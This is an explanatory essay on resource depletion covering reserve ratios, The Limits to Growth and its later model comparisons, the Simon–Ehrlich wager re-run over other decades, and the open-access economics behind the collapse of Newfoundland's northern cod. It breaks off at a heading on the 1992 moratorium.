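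Reserves make up about a fifth of estimated copper resources. Flanagan's *Copper* (2026), part of the U.S. Geological Survey's annual summaries, cites the Survey's assessment for 2015, which estimated that there were 1.5 billion tons of identified copper and another 3.5 billion tons undiscovered.

New discoveries are the most familiar source of additions to reserves, but companies also drill around the edges of known deposits and find that they extend further than expected. Reserves can also grow without new drilling targets when engineers recover more of the oil in a field. If a field holds a billion barrels and the share they can extract rises from 30 to 40 percent, reserves grow by 100 million barrels.

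Assumptions about prices and technology can have a very large effect on estimates of recoverable oil. Linden cites a 1992 study for the US Department of Energy that put the country's remaining recoverable oil at 99 to 204 billion barrels, depending on those assumptions. Proved reserves were then about 25 billion barrels.

Some changes in reserves come only from changes in what is counted. Australia has 100 million tons of copper reserves in Flanagan's table, but only 27 million under the stricter code that Australian mining companies follow when they report to investors. World oil reserves have risen to about 1,700 billion barrels since Linden wrote, and about half of that increase came from counting Canada's oil sands and Venezuela's extra-heavy oil, which geologists had known about for decades.

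### Three disputed estimates

In 1920 the US Geological Survey estimated the world's recoverable oil at 60 billion barrels, according to Deming. By 1998 producers had extracted about 800 billion. The Survey had tried to estimate the whole recoverable supply, not just known reserves, but companies had barely begun to explore the Middle East and nobody could judge how much oil was there.

Phosphate reserves were revised much more suddenly. Phosphate rock supplies most of the phosphorus in fertiliser, and crops cannot grow without phosphorus. In 2009 Dana Cordell and colleagues fitted a Hubbert-style curve to the reserve figures and concluded that output would peak around 2030. At the time, the Geological Survey put world reserves at 16 billion tons, about 100 years of output. Its 2011 summary put them at 65 billion, or about 370 years. Nearly all the increase came from Morocco and Western Sahara,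 where the estimate rose from 5.7 billion tons to 50 billion.

The Survey added the 44 billion tons of rock after adopting a 2010 report by the International Fertilizer Development Center, which drew largely on older Moroccan studies rather than a new discovery. J. D. Edixhoven and colleagues objected in 2014 that the report used a looser definition of reserves and so counted material that earlier authors would have called a resource. If they are right, the new ratio is not comparable with the old one. But even if 65 billion tons is too high, the revision exposed a mistake in the forecast of a peak around 2030, which had treated reserves, a working inventory, as nearly all the rock left.

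The third dispute is over the reserves declared by members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC). Between about 1984 and 1990, several members raised their declared reserves by roughly 300 billion barrels in total without announcing discoveries on that scale. OPEC was limiting each member's output at the time, and members expected larger reserves to support a claim to a larger quota. Some then reported almost the same figure year after year while they kept pumping. The petroleum geologist Colin Campbell rejected the declared figures and estimated that world reserves were 659 billion barrels at the end of 1996.

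Part of the increase may have corrected earlier figures that were too low, because the Western companies that ran these fields until the 1970s had little reason to prove more oil than they needed. In 2019 Saudi Arabia published an outside audit that put its reserves slightly above the official figure, though most other OPEC members have never allowed one. Without the 300 billion barrels, world reserves would have grown from 648 billion at the end of 1980 to about 720 billion at the start of 1998. Most of the reported growth would disappear, but companies would still have replaced all the oil they extracted.

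### The indices of 1972

The most famous use of reserve ratios is in *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972). A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, a private group concerned with global problems. The book contains a table of mineral reserves and a computer model of the world economy, and people who later argued about the book often confused the two.

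The table gives three figures for each mineral. The static index is the reserve-to-production ratio. The exponential index assumes that use keeps growing at its recent rate, and comes from the formula that Bartlett later popularised. The third repeats the exponential calculation with five times the known reserves.

| Resource | Static index (years) | Exponential index (years) | Exponential index with five times the reserves (years) |
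|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Aluminium | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |

Counting from 1970, oil would have run out in 1990 and copper in 1991 according to the second column. Even with the fivefold allowance, gold would have run out by 1999, copper by 2018 and oil by 2020. Copper's static index is now 43 years, higher than it was in 1970.

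The copper mined since 1970 and today's reserves together come to six times the 1970 reserves, a little more than the five times that *The Limits to Growth* assumed. But using six instead of five would have moved the projected exhaustion date only from 2018 to 2022. The assumed growth rate of 4.6 percent a year caused most of the error. Copper use has grown about half as fast, and at 2.3 percent a year, five times the 1970 reserves would last 71 years, until 2041.

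Meadows and colleagues wrote that actual availability would depend on ore grades, costs, new technology, demand and substitution, and they did not present these dates as their forecast. They ran a separate model of a metal like chromium to show how these factors interact. In that run, better mining methods keep the price low for decades as ore grades fall. Then technology falls behind, the price climbs, and users economise or switch to other metals. Mining almost stops after 125 years, with about 5 percent of the original supply still in the ground. With twice the reserves, this happens after 145 years.

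Critics nevertheless spread the claim that the book had predicted exhaustion by 1990. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, traces the claim to a 1972 review and notes that even the United Nations Environment Programme repeated it thirty years later. The book's wording made the mistake easy to make. Meadows and colleagues called the exponential index a resource's "probable lifetime" if growth in use continued, and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at that rate.

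### The standard run

The computer model, World3, tracks population, industrial capital, farming, pollution and a single stock that stands for all nonrenewable resources. For the standard run, the team assumed no great change in how people behave and a 1970 resource stock that would last 250 years at that year's rate of use, far longer than most figures in the table.

Industry grows and uses up the stock of resources. As the best deposits run out, companies have to put more of their capital into mining and less into everything else. Eventually they invest too little to replace worn-out machines and factories, and industrial output falls. Farms depend on fertiliser and fuel from industry, so food production falls too. The population keeps growing for a while, then declines as death rates rise.

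*The Limits to Growth* then varied its assumptions. With twice the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse. With recycling and strict pollution control added, farmland ran short. A supply that would last 250 years at constant use lasts 60 years if use grows 4 percent a year, and doubling the supply adds only 16 years. This is roughly why larger stocks made so little difference in the model.

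These runs were scenarios, and Meadows and colleagues said that the exact timing of events in them was "not meaningful". But they also made two firm, conditional forecasts. Without a major change in the present system, growth in population and industry would "certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". And if resource use kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be extremely costly in a hundred years, whatever discoveries or inventions people made. Both deadlines fall in about 2072. They also quoted, without disagreeing, a warning that silver, tin and uranium might be in short supply by 2000 even at higher prices. The warning was wrong about tin, whose real price in 1995 was half its 1960 level.

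### Comparisons with later data

The Australian researcher Graham Turner (2008) compared the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well, while the runs with advanced technology or stabilising policies fitted poorly. He repeated the exercise in *Is Global Collapse Imminent?* (2014) and noted that collapse in the standard run begins in about 2015, with a sharp fall in industrial output per person. That fall did not happen. The economist John Quiggin had pointed out in a 2014 reply with the same title that 2015 was a bold date to give when it was less than four months away.

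Herrington used a revised version of the model and ten variables. The standard run was no longer among the best fits, and two other scenarios fit better, one with twice the resources and one with very rapid technological progress. Growth stops in both, but only the first ends in collapse. She warned that the scenarios hardly differ before 2020, so a few more years of data could change the ranking.

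Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, used a computer to adjust 35 of the model's parameters to fit about fifty years of data, which reduced the average error by 18 percent. The adjusted model still collapses from resource depletion between 2024 and 2030, although they cautioned against relying on the timing. There was no sign of such a collapse by late 2026.

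Some of the adjusted values are hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force came out at 1.02, although a share cannot exceed 1. The delay before pollution takes effect went from 20 years to 116. The team had no measure of the remaining stock of resources, so it used changes in fossil fuel consumption, which cannot show how close the stock is to running out.

All these comparisons share the difficulty that Cavallo found in Hubbert's curves. Population and industrial output rise in every scenario until the turning point, and they rose in the real world too. A close fit is therefore good evidence that the model describes growth, but very weak evidence about the decline, which is what people dispute.

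### What the critics said

Economists objected above all that World3 has no price mechanism. Robert Solow and Carl Kaysen argued that scarcity would raise prices, and that higher prices would bring substitutes and new methods. *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973), by William Nordhaus, criticized World3's immediate predecessor, built by the engineer Jay Forrester. Nordhaus objected that Forrester had not tested the model's relationships against evidence, and showed that its results changed greatly under different assumptions about technology and substitution.

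The complaint about data also applies to World3. Meadows and colleagues admitted that the effect of global pollution on life expectancy was almost totally unknown. They assumed that a tenfold increase in pollution would have almost no effect and that a hundredfold increase would do great harm. They argued that changing this and other assumed relationships did not alter the general pattern of growth and collapse, because the pattern came from the model's structure.

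Defenders still give that answer. *The HANDY model with non-renewable resources and societal effects* (2026) reports it alongside the objection that a model with so many parameters cannot support long-term predictions. But if the model's structure is wrong, every run will share the error. World3 contains a fixed stock of resources, which higher prices cannot increase. Researchers can add technological progress by hand, as the 1972 team did, but a run with progress set on a schedule does not test Solow's claim that scarcity speeds it up.

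Solow's argument is much stronger for metals than for pollution, since prices often leave out the harm that pollution does. Solow expected governments to correct this with taxes and regulation. Herrington answers that they have done so only in part, and cites an estimate that fossil fuel subsidies, including the cost of untaxed damage, came to 6.4 percent of world output. Jørgen Randers, who co-wrote the book, had concluded by 2000 that fossil fuels were more plentiful than the standard run assumed and that pollution, especially greenhouse gases, would stop growth. This version of the book's thesis, which no longer depends on minerals running out, is now the more defensible one.

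### What the ratio is good for

A reserve-to-production ratio is useful for planning over a decade or two. If the reserves are honestly reported, companies know where to find at least that much and can extract it profitably at today's prices. A ratio that falls for years while prices are high and companies are free to explore is a warning, because it suggests that they are looking and not finding. A ratio shorter than the time it takes to open a new mine is also a warning.

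The reserve-to-production ratio is a poor guide to prices because it doesn't measure how fast producers can extract the reserves. In 1998, when reserves equaled 43 years of production, Linden cited an official American projection that oil would stay at about $20 a barrel until 2020. In 2008 the price averaged close to $100.

A predicted exhaustion date that keeps moving later, as the one for AI's training text has, does not prove that a resource is unlimited. Every ton that companies add to reserves comes from the rest of McKelvey's rectangle, usually from a poorer part. American copper miners worked ore of around 2 percent copper in the early twentieth century, and large mines now often work ore of about half a percent. At that grade, miners have to dig and crush about 200 tons of ore for each ton of copper, up from about 50. Flanagan reports that lower grades reduced output at several American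 mines in 2025. Turner similarly notes that oil takes more and more energy to extract.

Falling ore grades don't prove scarcity either, since miners also turn to poorer ore when a new method makes it cheap to use. The chromium model run in *The Limits to Growth* shows how the use of poorer ore can continue for a long time and then stop, with little warning in the price. Meadows and colleagues quoted a geologist who said that mining ordinary granite would leave at least 2,000 tons of waste for each ton of metal, and that cheap energy would do little to reduce the labour and capital needed to deal with that waste.

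## The Simon–Ehrlich wager and its result in other decades

In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich and the economist Julian Simon bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Simon won, and textbooks and newspaper columns still cite the result as evidence that markets overcome scarcity. Economists have since applied the bet to other decades and found that Ehrlich would often have won.

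Ehrlich had become famous with *The Population Bomb* (1968), which revived Malthus's argument. He predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s whatever governments did, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. In 1971 he and the scientist John Holdren applied the same reasoning to resources in general. They wrote that any population growing in a finite environment, whether bacteria in a dish or people on a planet, eventually meets a limit.

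Simon set out the opposite view in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), whose title refers to human ingenuity. He argued that a growing population causes shortages but also provides the people who solve them. Like most economists, he expected a higher price to bring new supplies and substitutes. He added that people keep the new methods after the shortage has passed, so the price ends up lower than before it began. This is a much stronger claim than the usual one, that new supply normally brings a price back towards its old level, because it requires a lasting improvement in methods.

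### The terms and the payment

Simon issued his challenge in *Social Science Quarterly*. Ehrlich had once said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. Simon instead offered to bet $10,000 that raw materials free of government control would not cost more in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any period longer than a year. Ehrlich accepted with Holdren and the ecologist John Harte, and Simon then cut the stake to $1,000.

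The three scientists chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each on 29 September 1980. If the same quantities cost more on 29 September 1990, after adjustment for inflation, Simon would pay the scientists the difference, and if the metals cost less, the scientists would pay him. The table gives the figures that most accounts of the bet reprint.

| Metal | Value in 1980 | Value in 1990, in 1980 dollars | Change |
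|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | $200 | $163 | −18.5% |
| Chromium | $200 | $120 | −40% |
| Nickel | $200 | $193 | −3.5% |
| Tin | $200 | $56 | −72% |
| Tungsten | $200 | $86 | −57% |

In October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a sheet of metal prices and a cheque for $576.07, signed by his wife Anne. According to Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021), the metals cost $1,003.93 at the end, almost exactly what they had cost ten years earlier. But consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent, so the basket would have had to cost $1,580 to keep its value. The payment was the difference:

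$1,580.00 − $1,003.93 = $576.07

That is a real fall of 36 percent. Ehrlich paid $576 in 1990 dollars, which was about $365 in 1980 dollars. The $576 is sometimes mistaken for the loss on the original $1,000, which would make the fall 58 percent. The table's figures add up to a loss of $382, so at least one of them must differ slightly from the price the two sides used.

Before adjustment for inflation, the basket as a whole rose slightly in price. Copper and nickel became more expensive, but by less than inflation. Several accounts also state, wrongly, that all five metals became cheaper even without the adjustment.

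### Why the metals became cheaper

Tin and tungsten caused about two-thirds of the loss. The U.S. Geological Survey's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013) describes what happened to tin. From 1956, the International Tin Council, a body of producing and consuming countries, supported the price by buying tin whenever it was cheap. A sharp recession in 1981–82 cut demand, and the council borrowed heavily to keep buying until it reached its credit limit in late 1985. The London Metal Exchange stopped trading tin for about three years, and the average American price fell from $5.96 a pound in 1985 to $3.83 in 1986.

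The council ran out of money partly for reasons Simon would have predicted. High prices in the 1970s had encouraged prospectors, who found rich deposits in the Brazilian Amazon. By the end of the 1980s, Brazil was producing about a quarter of the world's tin. Packaging companies had also switched to aluminium and plastic. Still, tin was an odd metal for Simon to accept, because he had offered to bet on materials that governments did not control.

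Tungsten goes mainly into hard cutting and drilling tools. Chinese mines exported large amounts of it cheaply in the 1980s, and toolmakers replaced some of it with ceramics. Copper producers cut their costs after the recession, and telephone companies began to use optical fibre and satellites instead of copper wire. New mines weakened one Canadian company's hold on the nickel market.

The settlement date mattered more than any of this for nickel and chromium. Both are used in stainless steel, demand for which boomed from 1987 to 1989. The price of ferrochromium, the alloy that steelmakers buy, rose from $893 a ton of contained chromium in 1987 to $1,609 in 1989. By then producers had built too much capacity, and the price dropped to $1,017 in 1990. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) notes that both metals would have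 risen in real terms if the bet had ended a year earlier.

Simon was also lucky with the starting date. Adjusted for inflation, tin cost 2.3 times as much in 1980 as in 1970, and several other metals were near a peak. Recession and the end of a boom would have lowered these high prices even if nobody had found a new deposit or a substitute. Optical fibre, ceramic tools and tin from Brazil are better evidence for Simon's mechanism, although nobody has measured how much of the 36 percent they account for.

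### The same bet in other decades

In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900. They took prices from the Geological Survey, adjusted them by the American consumer price index, and put equal sums into the five metals each time. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent. He would have won 59.5 percent of the 84 bets that ran for 25 years. The decade of the actual bet, 1980 to 1990, was among his 15 worst.

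The average gain depends heavily on a single decade. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski's 2009 draft of *Luck or Skill* stopped at 2007 and gave an average of 10.5 percent over 98 bets. If one more bet raised the average to 12.8 percent, that bet must have returned roughly 240 percent. It ran from 1998, when metal prices were in a slump, to 2008, when a boom caused by China's growth was at its height.

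The Breakthrough Institute's *Betting Against Apocalyptic Thinking* reports that the historian Paul Sabin, who wrote a book about the wager, attributes Ehrlich's majority of wins largely to the collapse of commodity prices after the First World War. Bets that started from those low prices would have paid Ehrlich well as prices recovered.

The Geological Survey's figures for tin and ferrochromium show how abruptly the winner can change. The table adjusts them by the consumer price index.

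| Decade | Real change in tin | Real change in ferrochromium |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | +129% | +14% |
| 1980–1990 | −71% | −34% |
| 1990–2000 | −27% | −41% |
| 2000–2010 | +165% | +138% |

In the last of these decades, $200 each of chromium and tin would have grown to about $1,005 in total, so Ehrlich would have won a five-metal bet even if copper, nickel and tungsten had all become worthless. After winning the original bet, Simon offered to go double or quits for any future date, but Ehrlich declined. *All bets are off* quotes a 2011 article in *The Economist* noting that all five metals had risen in price since that offer.

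In *Better lucky than good* (2022), Ross Emmett and Jesse Grabowski analysed the bet as an investment and asked how well each man had chosen, given what he could have known in 1980. Simon was in effect a short seller, someone who sells a thing for later delivery and profits if its price falls before then, and Ehrlich held the opposite position. According to *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022), they concluded that Simon should have insisted on as many materials as possible, since a wide basket depends less on chance. Ehrlich could have chosen a basket with a better expected return for the same risk, though a more diversified one would still have lost in that decade. Emmett and Grabowski also simulated the bet many times, and Simon won 37 percent of the runs.

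That figure is close to the 38 percent that Kiel and colleagues found for him, but it adds little independent support. A simulation of metal prices has to take its trend and swings from past prices, and both teams used prices from much the same century.

The winner also varies by decade with a much wider basket of commodities. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, used David Jacks's index of 42 commodities, extended to 2024. With the whole index, Simon would have won in the 1980s and 1990s. Ehrlich would have won in the 2000s, because the index was higher in 2010 than in 2000. Prices mostly fell in the 2010s.

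### Prices measured against wages

Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight*, changed the measure. They divided each price by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers, which gives the hours someone must work to buy the metal. Over 110 ten-year bets up to 2019, they gave Simon 54.2 percent of the wins. (No whole number of wins out of 110 gives exactly that share, so there is a small slip somewhere.)

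Pricing metals in hours of work favors Simon because wages tend to grow faster than consumer prices. If pay rises 1.5 percent a year faster than prices in general, a metal whose real price never changes still becomes 14 percent cheaper in hours of work over a decade, as do almost all other consumer goods. The measure suits Simon's broad claim that scarcity has not made people poorer, but it is less suited to judging whether metals have become scarcer compared with other goods, which was the subject of the bet.

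*Luck or insight* has a second result that favours Simon much more. The original contract was void if the United States was at war in September 1990, so Pooley and Tupy removed the war years, and Simon won 69.9 percent of the remaining 73 bets. But they treated the War on Terror, which began in 2001, as a war, so they also removed years of the Chinese boom in which Ehrlich did best. Few people in 1980 would have expected the clause to exclude years like those.

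Over longer periods the wage measure strongly favors Simon, but the gains are unstable. Pooley and Tupy calculated for Cato Unbound that an hour of blue-collar work bought about nine times as much of the basket in 2018 as in 1900. Human Progress' *Update on the Five Metals from the Simon–Ehrlich Bet* implies that by 2022 it bought six to seven times as much as in 1900. If the two averages are comparable, about a third of the gain disappeared in four years.

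### How to read the percentages

The 99 bets in the study by Kiel and colleagues overlap, so a single boom or slump decides many of them at once. The bet for 1980–1990, for example, shares nine of its ten years with the bet for 1981–1991. If the bets were independent, Ehrlich's 61 wins would be impressive, because a fair coin tossed 99 times comes up heads at least that often in only about 1 percent of trials. But 109 years contain only ten decades that do not overlap, and a fair coin tossed ten times comes up heads at least six times, a similar share, in 38 percent of trials. In 2005, David McClintick and Ross Emmett examined the separate decades of the twentieth century and gave Simon five of the ten by large margins.

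The rules of the bet also favoured Ehrlich for a reason unrelated to scarcity. Suppose metal prices have no trend, and each metal is independently as likely to double in price as to halve. A metal that doubles gains $200, while one that halves loses only $100. Ehrlich then wins if at least two of the five metals double, which happens 81 percent of the time. Real metals tend to rise and fall together, which makes his advantage smaller. It is still probably one reason why he wins most bets on the whole basket but only about half when each metal is scored separately, as Our World in Data did.

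This also weakens the advice that Simon should have bet on more materials. A wider basket makes the result depend less on chance changes in any one metal's price, but in this example it would make Ehrlich even more likely to win. It helps Simon only if prices are falling fast enough to outweigh this effect.

Simon's win in the original 1980–1990 wager doesn't depend on how one measures inflation. If the consumer price index overstated inflation by one percentage point a year, the real price of the basket fell by about 30 percent instead of 36. In a close decade, the same correction would change the winner. The choice of product also affects the size of the fall. From 1980 to 1990, the real price of chromium ore fell by 28 percent, that of ferrochromium by 34 percent and that of pure chromium metal by 46 percent.

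### The offer of 1995

In May 1995 Simon wrote in the *San Francisco Chronicle* that he would bet on any trend in material human welfare improving. Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider replied within days, offering to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends, as The Scientist's *Notebook* reported at the time. They predicted that all 15 would worsen by 2004.

*The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch* reprints the list. Five of the bets predicted higher temperatures, more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in the atmosphere, more ozone near the ground, and more sulphur dioxide from Asia. Five more predicted less cropland, farm soil, rice and wheat, firewood in developing countries, and ocean fish per person. The others predicted smaller tropical forests, fewer species, more deaths from AIDS, lower sperm counts, and a wider wealth gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

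Simon refused all 15 bets. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that athletes would perform better at the next Olympics, and his opponents wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He was willing to bet on life expectancy or food supply, but not on physical conditions that might or might not affect them.

Schneider thought this was an evasion. In the same newspaper article, Simon had claimed that every measure of environmental as well as material welfare had improved, and Schneider could not see how that excluded the state of the ozone layer. He had a point about the claim, although the bet Simon had offered was narrower. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), the Ehrlichs later admitted that one purpose of their offer had been to show that Simon would not back his own rhetoric. They also called bets a poor way to settle disputes about the human future.

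Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak (2021), in *Care to Wager Again*, checked who would have won if Simon had accepted Ehrlich and Schneider's bet. *Truth Serum*, a commentary by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports their score for 2004 as eleven wins for Ehrlich and Schneider, one for Simon and three that the data could not settle. With the latest data they could find, Ehrlich and Schneider had nine wins and Simon had three, again with three unsettled. Deaths from AIDS, for example, had risen by 2004 but later fell steeply.

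They then scored the measures that Simon had said he would accept. Life expectancy rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004, and food supply per person also rose. People ate 7 percent more fish each, because farmed fish made up for a shrinking ocean catch. Of the measures Simon suggested, only skin cancer went against him. Desrochers and colleagues took this as support for his optimism, but a bet tests two theories only where they predict different results, and each side had simply named trends it expected to win on. Simon could believe everything in *The Ultimate Resource* and still expect more carbon dioxide in the air, and Ehrlich could expect life expectancy to keep rising for another decade.

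### What one decade of prices can show

The 1980 bet did meet that condition, since Ehrlich expected the metals' prices to rise and Simon expected them to fall. Its weakness is that booms and slumps can easily hide a trend over ten years. Suppose they typically move the basket's real price by about 40 percent in either direction (one standard deviation). Simon would then win about 60 percent of the time if the underlying trend were a fall of 1 percent a year, and still about 40 percent of the time if it were a rise of 1 percent a year. Someone who first thought the two trends equally likely should be only about 60 percent confident of the falling one after seeing Simon win.

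If scarcity were pushing prices up by 5 percent a year, Simon would win only about 11 percent of such bets. After Simon's win, the same undecided person, choosing between that trend and a slow fall, should be about 84 percent confident of the slow fall. The wager is therefore fairly good evidence against the rapid depletion Ehrlich feared in 1980, but weak evidence for Simon's claim that materials keep getting cheaper.

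Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, described the argument that Ehrlich should have bet on a physical measure instead, such as ore grades or the capital needed per ton of metal. Simon would also have expected ore grades to fall, so a bet on them could not have settled the dispute. Capital per ton would have been a better choice because Simon's theory implies that it should decline, but Meadows noted that such figures are hard to find.

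A longer bet on prices would also have been a better test, and Simon's original challenge was about the long run. Kirchner found that copper and chromium cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980, when the bet began, while nickel and tin cost less and the index of 42 commodities was lower.

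## Fisheries and other resources that did run out

Simon and Ehrlich bet on metals, which companies own and sell. In 1995, Ehrlich and Schneider offered to bet that there would be less ocean fish per person. This was a safer bet because fishing across much of the sea was what economists call open access, meaning that anyone could take fish and nobody could charge for them or limit the total catch. Several forecasts that an open-access resource would run short have come true.

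In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* (1954), the Canadian economist H. Scott Gordon argued that most overfishing happens because nobody earns rent on fish left in the sea, whereas a mine owner can earn it on ore left in the ground. That same year, the biologist Milner Schaefer published a model of how a fished stock grows, and economists combined it with Gordon's theory.

### The Gordon–Schaefer model

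In the model, a fish stock grows each year by

G = rB(1 − B/K)

where B is the weight of fish in the sea, K is the weight the sea would support if nobody fished, and r is the growth rate of a very small stock. This is the logistic equation that Hubbert used for oil extraction, but here it describes fish replacing themselves. Growth is slow when there are few parents and slow again when the stock is near K and food is short. It is fastest at half of K.

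The yearly catch is

C = qEB

where E is the number of boats and q is the share of the stock that one boat catches in a year. If fish sell at a price p and a boat costs c a year to run, including a normal return for its owner, the fleet's profit is pqEB − cE.

Suppose a fishing ground could support 1 million tonnes of fish, r is 0.4, and each boat catches a thousandth of the stock. A boat costs $400,000 a year and fish sell for $1,000 a tonne. The first boat catches 1,000 tonnes and earns $1 million. Its profit attracts others, and they keep coming until the stock has shrunk so much that a boat only just covers its costs. At that point pqB = c, so

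B = c/(pq) = 400,000 / (1,000 × 0.001) = 400,000 tonnes

A stock of that size grows by 0.4 × 400,000 × 0.6 = 96,000 tonnes a year, which is what 240 boats catch. The table also shows what happens if the price doubles, and how a single owner would maximize yearly profit.

| | Price per tonne | Stock (tonnes) | Boats | Yearly catch (tonnes) | Yearly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | $1,000 | 400,000 | 240 | 96,000 | None |
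| Open access | $2,000 | 200,000 | 320 | 64,000 | None |
| Single owner | $1,000 | 700,000 | 120 | 84,000 | $36 million |
| Single owner | $2,000 | 600,000 | 160 | 96,000 | $128 million |

Under open access, doubling the price halves the stock. The catch rises at first, because new boats arrive while fish are still plentiful, but ends up a third lower than before. Parzival Copes named this pattern in *The Backward-Bending Supply Curve of the Fishing Industry*. The single owner also fishes harder at the higher price, but keeps 600,000 tonnes in the sea and sells more fish every year.

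Better equipment has the same effect as a higher price. If sonar doubles q, the break-even stock halves. In an owned mine, by contrast, high prices and better methods usually add to reserves. The break-even stock, c/(pq), contains neither r nor K, so how far an open-access fleet runs down a stock does not depend on how fast the fish breed.

A single owner does not always protect a stock either. The mathematician Colin Clark showed in 1973 that if animals multiply more slowly than money grows at interest, an owner who cares only about profit may earn the most by killing them all and investing the proceeds.

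### Huxley and the cod

In his *Inaugural Address* (1883) to a fisheries conference in London, the biologist Thomas Henry Huxley called the great sea fisheries, including cod and herring, "inexhaustible". He calculated that a square mile of the cod shoals off Norway's Lofoten Islands held at least 120 million fish, while all the Norwegian fisheries together caught no more than 80 million a year. The cod in that square mile would eat 840 million herring a week, about twice as many as Norwegians caught. Huxley concluded that people took less than 5 percent of the fish and that predators killed far more.

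He limited the claim to "our present modes of fishing", which then meant mostly sails, hooks and small nets. He also thought people could exhaust salmon rivers and oyster beds, where they caused a large share of the deaths. He recommended that the state grant property rights in oyster beds near the coast.

Catches of northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and southern Labrador, were consistent with his view for another seventy years. *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) puts the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year. *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (Schijns, Froese and colleagues, 2021) gives 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes a year from the early sixteenth century to the 1950s, but Holm, Hayes and Nicholls (2022) argue in *Comment on 'Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada'* that catches were substantially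 higher for much of that time.

Fishing methods changed in the 1950s, when European factory trawlers began to stay at sea for months, freeze their catch on board, and fish the deep water where cod gather to spawn. The table combines figures from Harris; Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*; Baird and Bishop's *Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL* (1985); and Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026).

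| Period | Northern cod catch (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|
| 1850–1950 | about 250,000 on average |
| 1959 | 360,000 |
| 1968 | 810,000 |
| 1978 | 139,000 |
| 1982–1990 | 219,000–269,000 |
| 2016–2024 | 9,500–15,700 |
| 2025 | 28,000 |

Foreign fleets took about 80 percent of the 1968 catch. Between 1962 and 1977, the weight of cod large enough to catch fell by 82 percent. An international commission set quotas from 1973, but Harris found them so high that the fleets could not have filled them. This first decline nearly fit the open-access model.

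### How Canada overestimated the stock

In 1977, Canada took control of the sea up to 200 nautical miles from its coast and excluded most foreign boats. Its fisheries department planned to let fleets catch about a fifth of the available cod each year so the stock could rebuild. In 1982 it forecast that the fishery would eventually yield 550,000 tonnes a year. The department raised the quota from 135,000 tonnes in 1978 to 266,000 in 1984.

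A fish stock is hard to count, so scientists often work backwards from the catch. In Harris's example, fleets catch 150,000 tonnes. If scientists think this was 25 percent of the stock, they will estimate the stock at 600,000 tonnes. If they think it was 15 percent, they will estimate 1 million. An error in the assumed share leads to an error in the stock estimate, and then in the quota.

The department estimated the share partly from the trawlers' catch per hour. Canadian crews were new to the offshore grounds in 1978, and their catch per hour rose over the next few years as they learned where to fish and acquired better equipment. Scientists took the rise as a sign that there were more cod. Harris's panel showed that the early years distorted the estimate of fishing mortality for 1988, which was 0.34 using trawler data from 1978 onwards and 0.45 using only data from 1986 onwards. A rate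 of 0.45 kills about 36 percent of the fish in a year if nothing else does, and the department's target of 0.20 kills about 18 percent. A research survey in 1986 had also found unusually many cod, probably because it took place at a different time of year.

Inshore fishers had noticed the trouble much earlier. Their traps and nets stayed in fixed places near the coast and caught only the cod that swam there in summer. According to *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics*, they reported that catch rates fell by 40 percent in traps and 75 percent in gillnets over the twelve years before the fishery closed, although they were fishing harder. In 1986 three biologists at Memorial University in Newfoundland, writing for an association of inshore fishers, argued that the department was underestimating how many cod the fleets killed, but the department kept to its own figures. Harris was told at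 hearing after hearing that "we told them so, but they wouldn't listen," and he thought officials were too committed to the belief that their strategy was working.

### Why the trawlers kept catching fish

In the Gordon–Schaefer model, fishing slows as the stock shrinks, because each boat catches less and some owners eventually give up. But this works only if q, the fraction of the stock caught per unit of fishing effort, stays the same, and for northern cod it did not.

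Jeffrey Hutchings, a Canadian fisheries biologist, analysed research trawls in *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod* (1996). Between 1981 and 1992, the share of trawls that caught less than 100 kilograms of cod rose from 76 to 97 percent, while the share that caught 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. Trawls that caught more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent of the total until 1992 and then disappeared. The remaining cod had kept gathering in a few dense shoals while cod grew scarce in the surrounding waters.

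A research ship samples the whole area, but a commercial skipper uses sonar to find the shoals. In the example above, a boat catches 400 tonnes when the stock is 400,000 tonnes. If the stock halves but the fish crowd together so that the boat can take twice the share, the boat still catches 400 tonnes. It covers its costs, so its owner has no financial reason to stop until the last shoals are gone.

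### The 1992 moratorium

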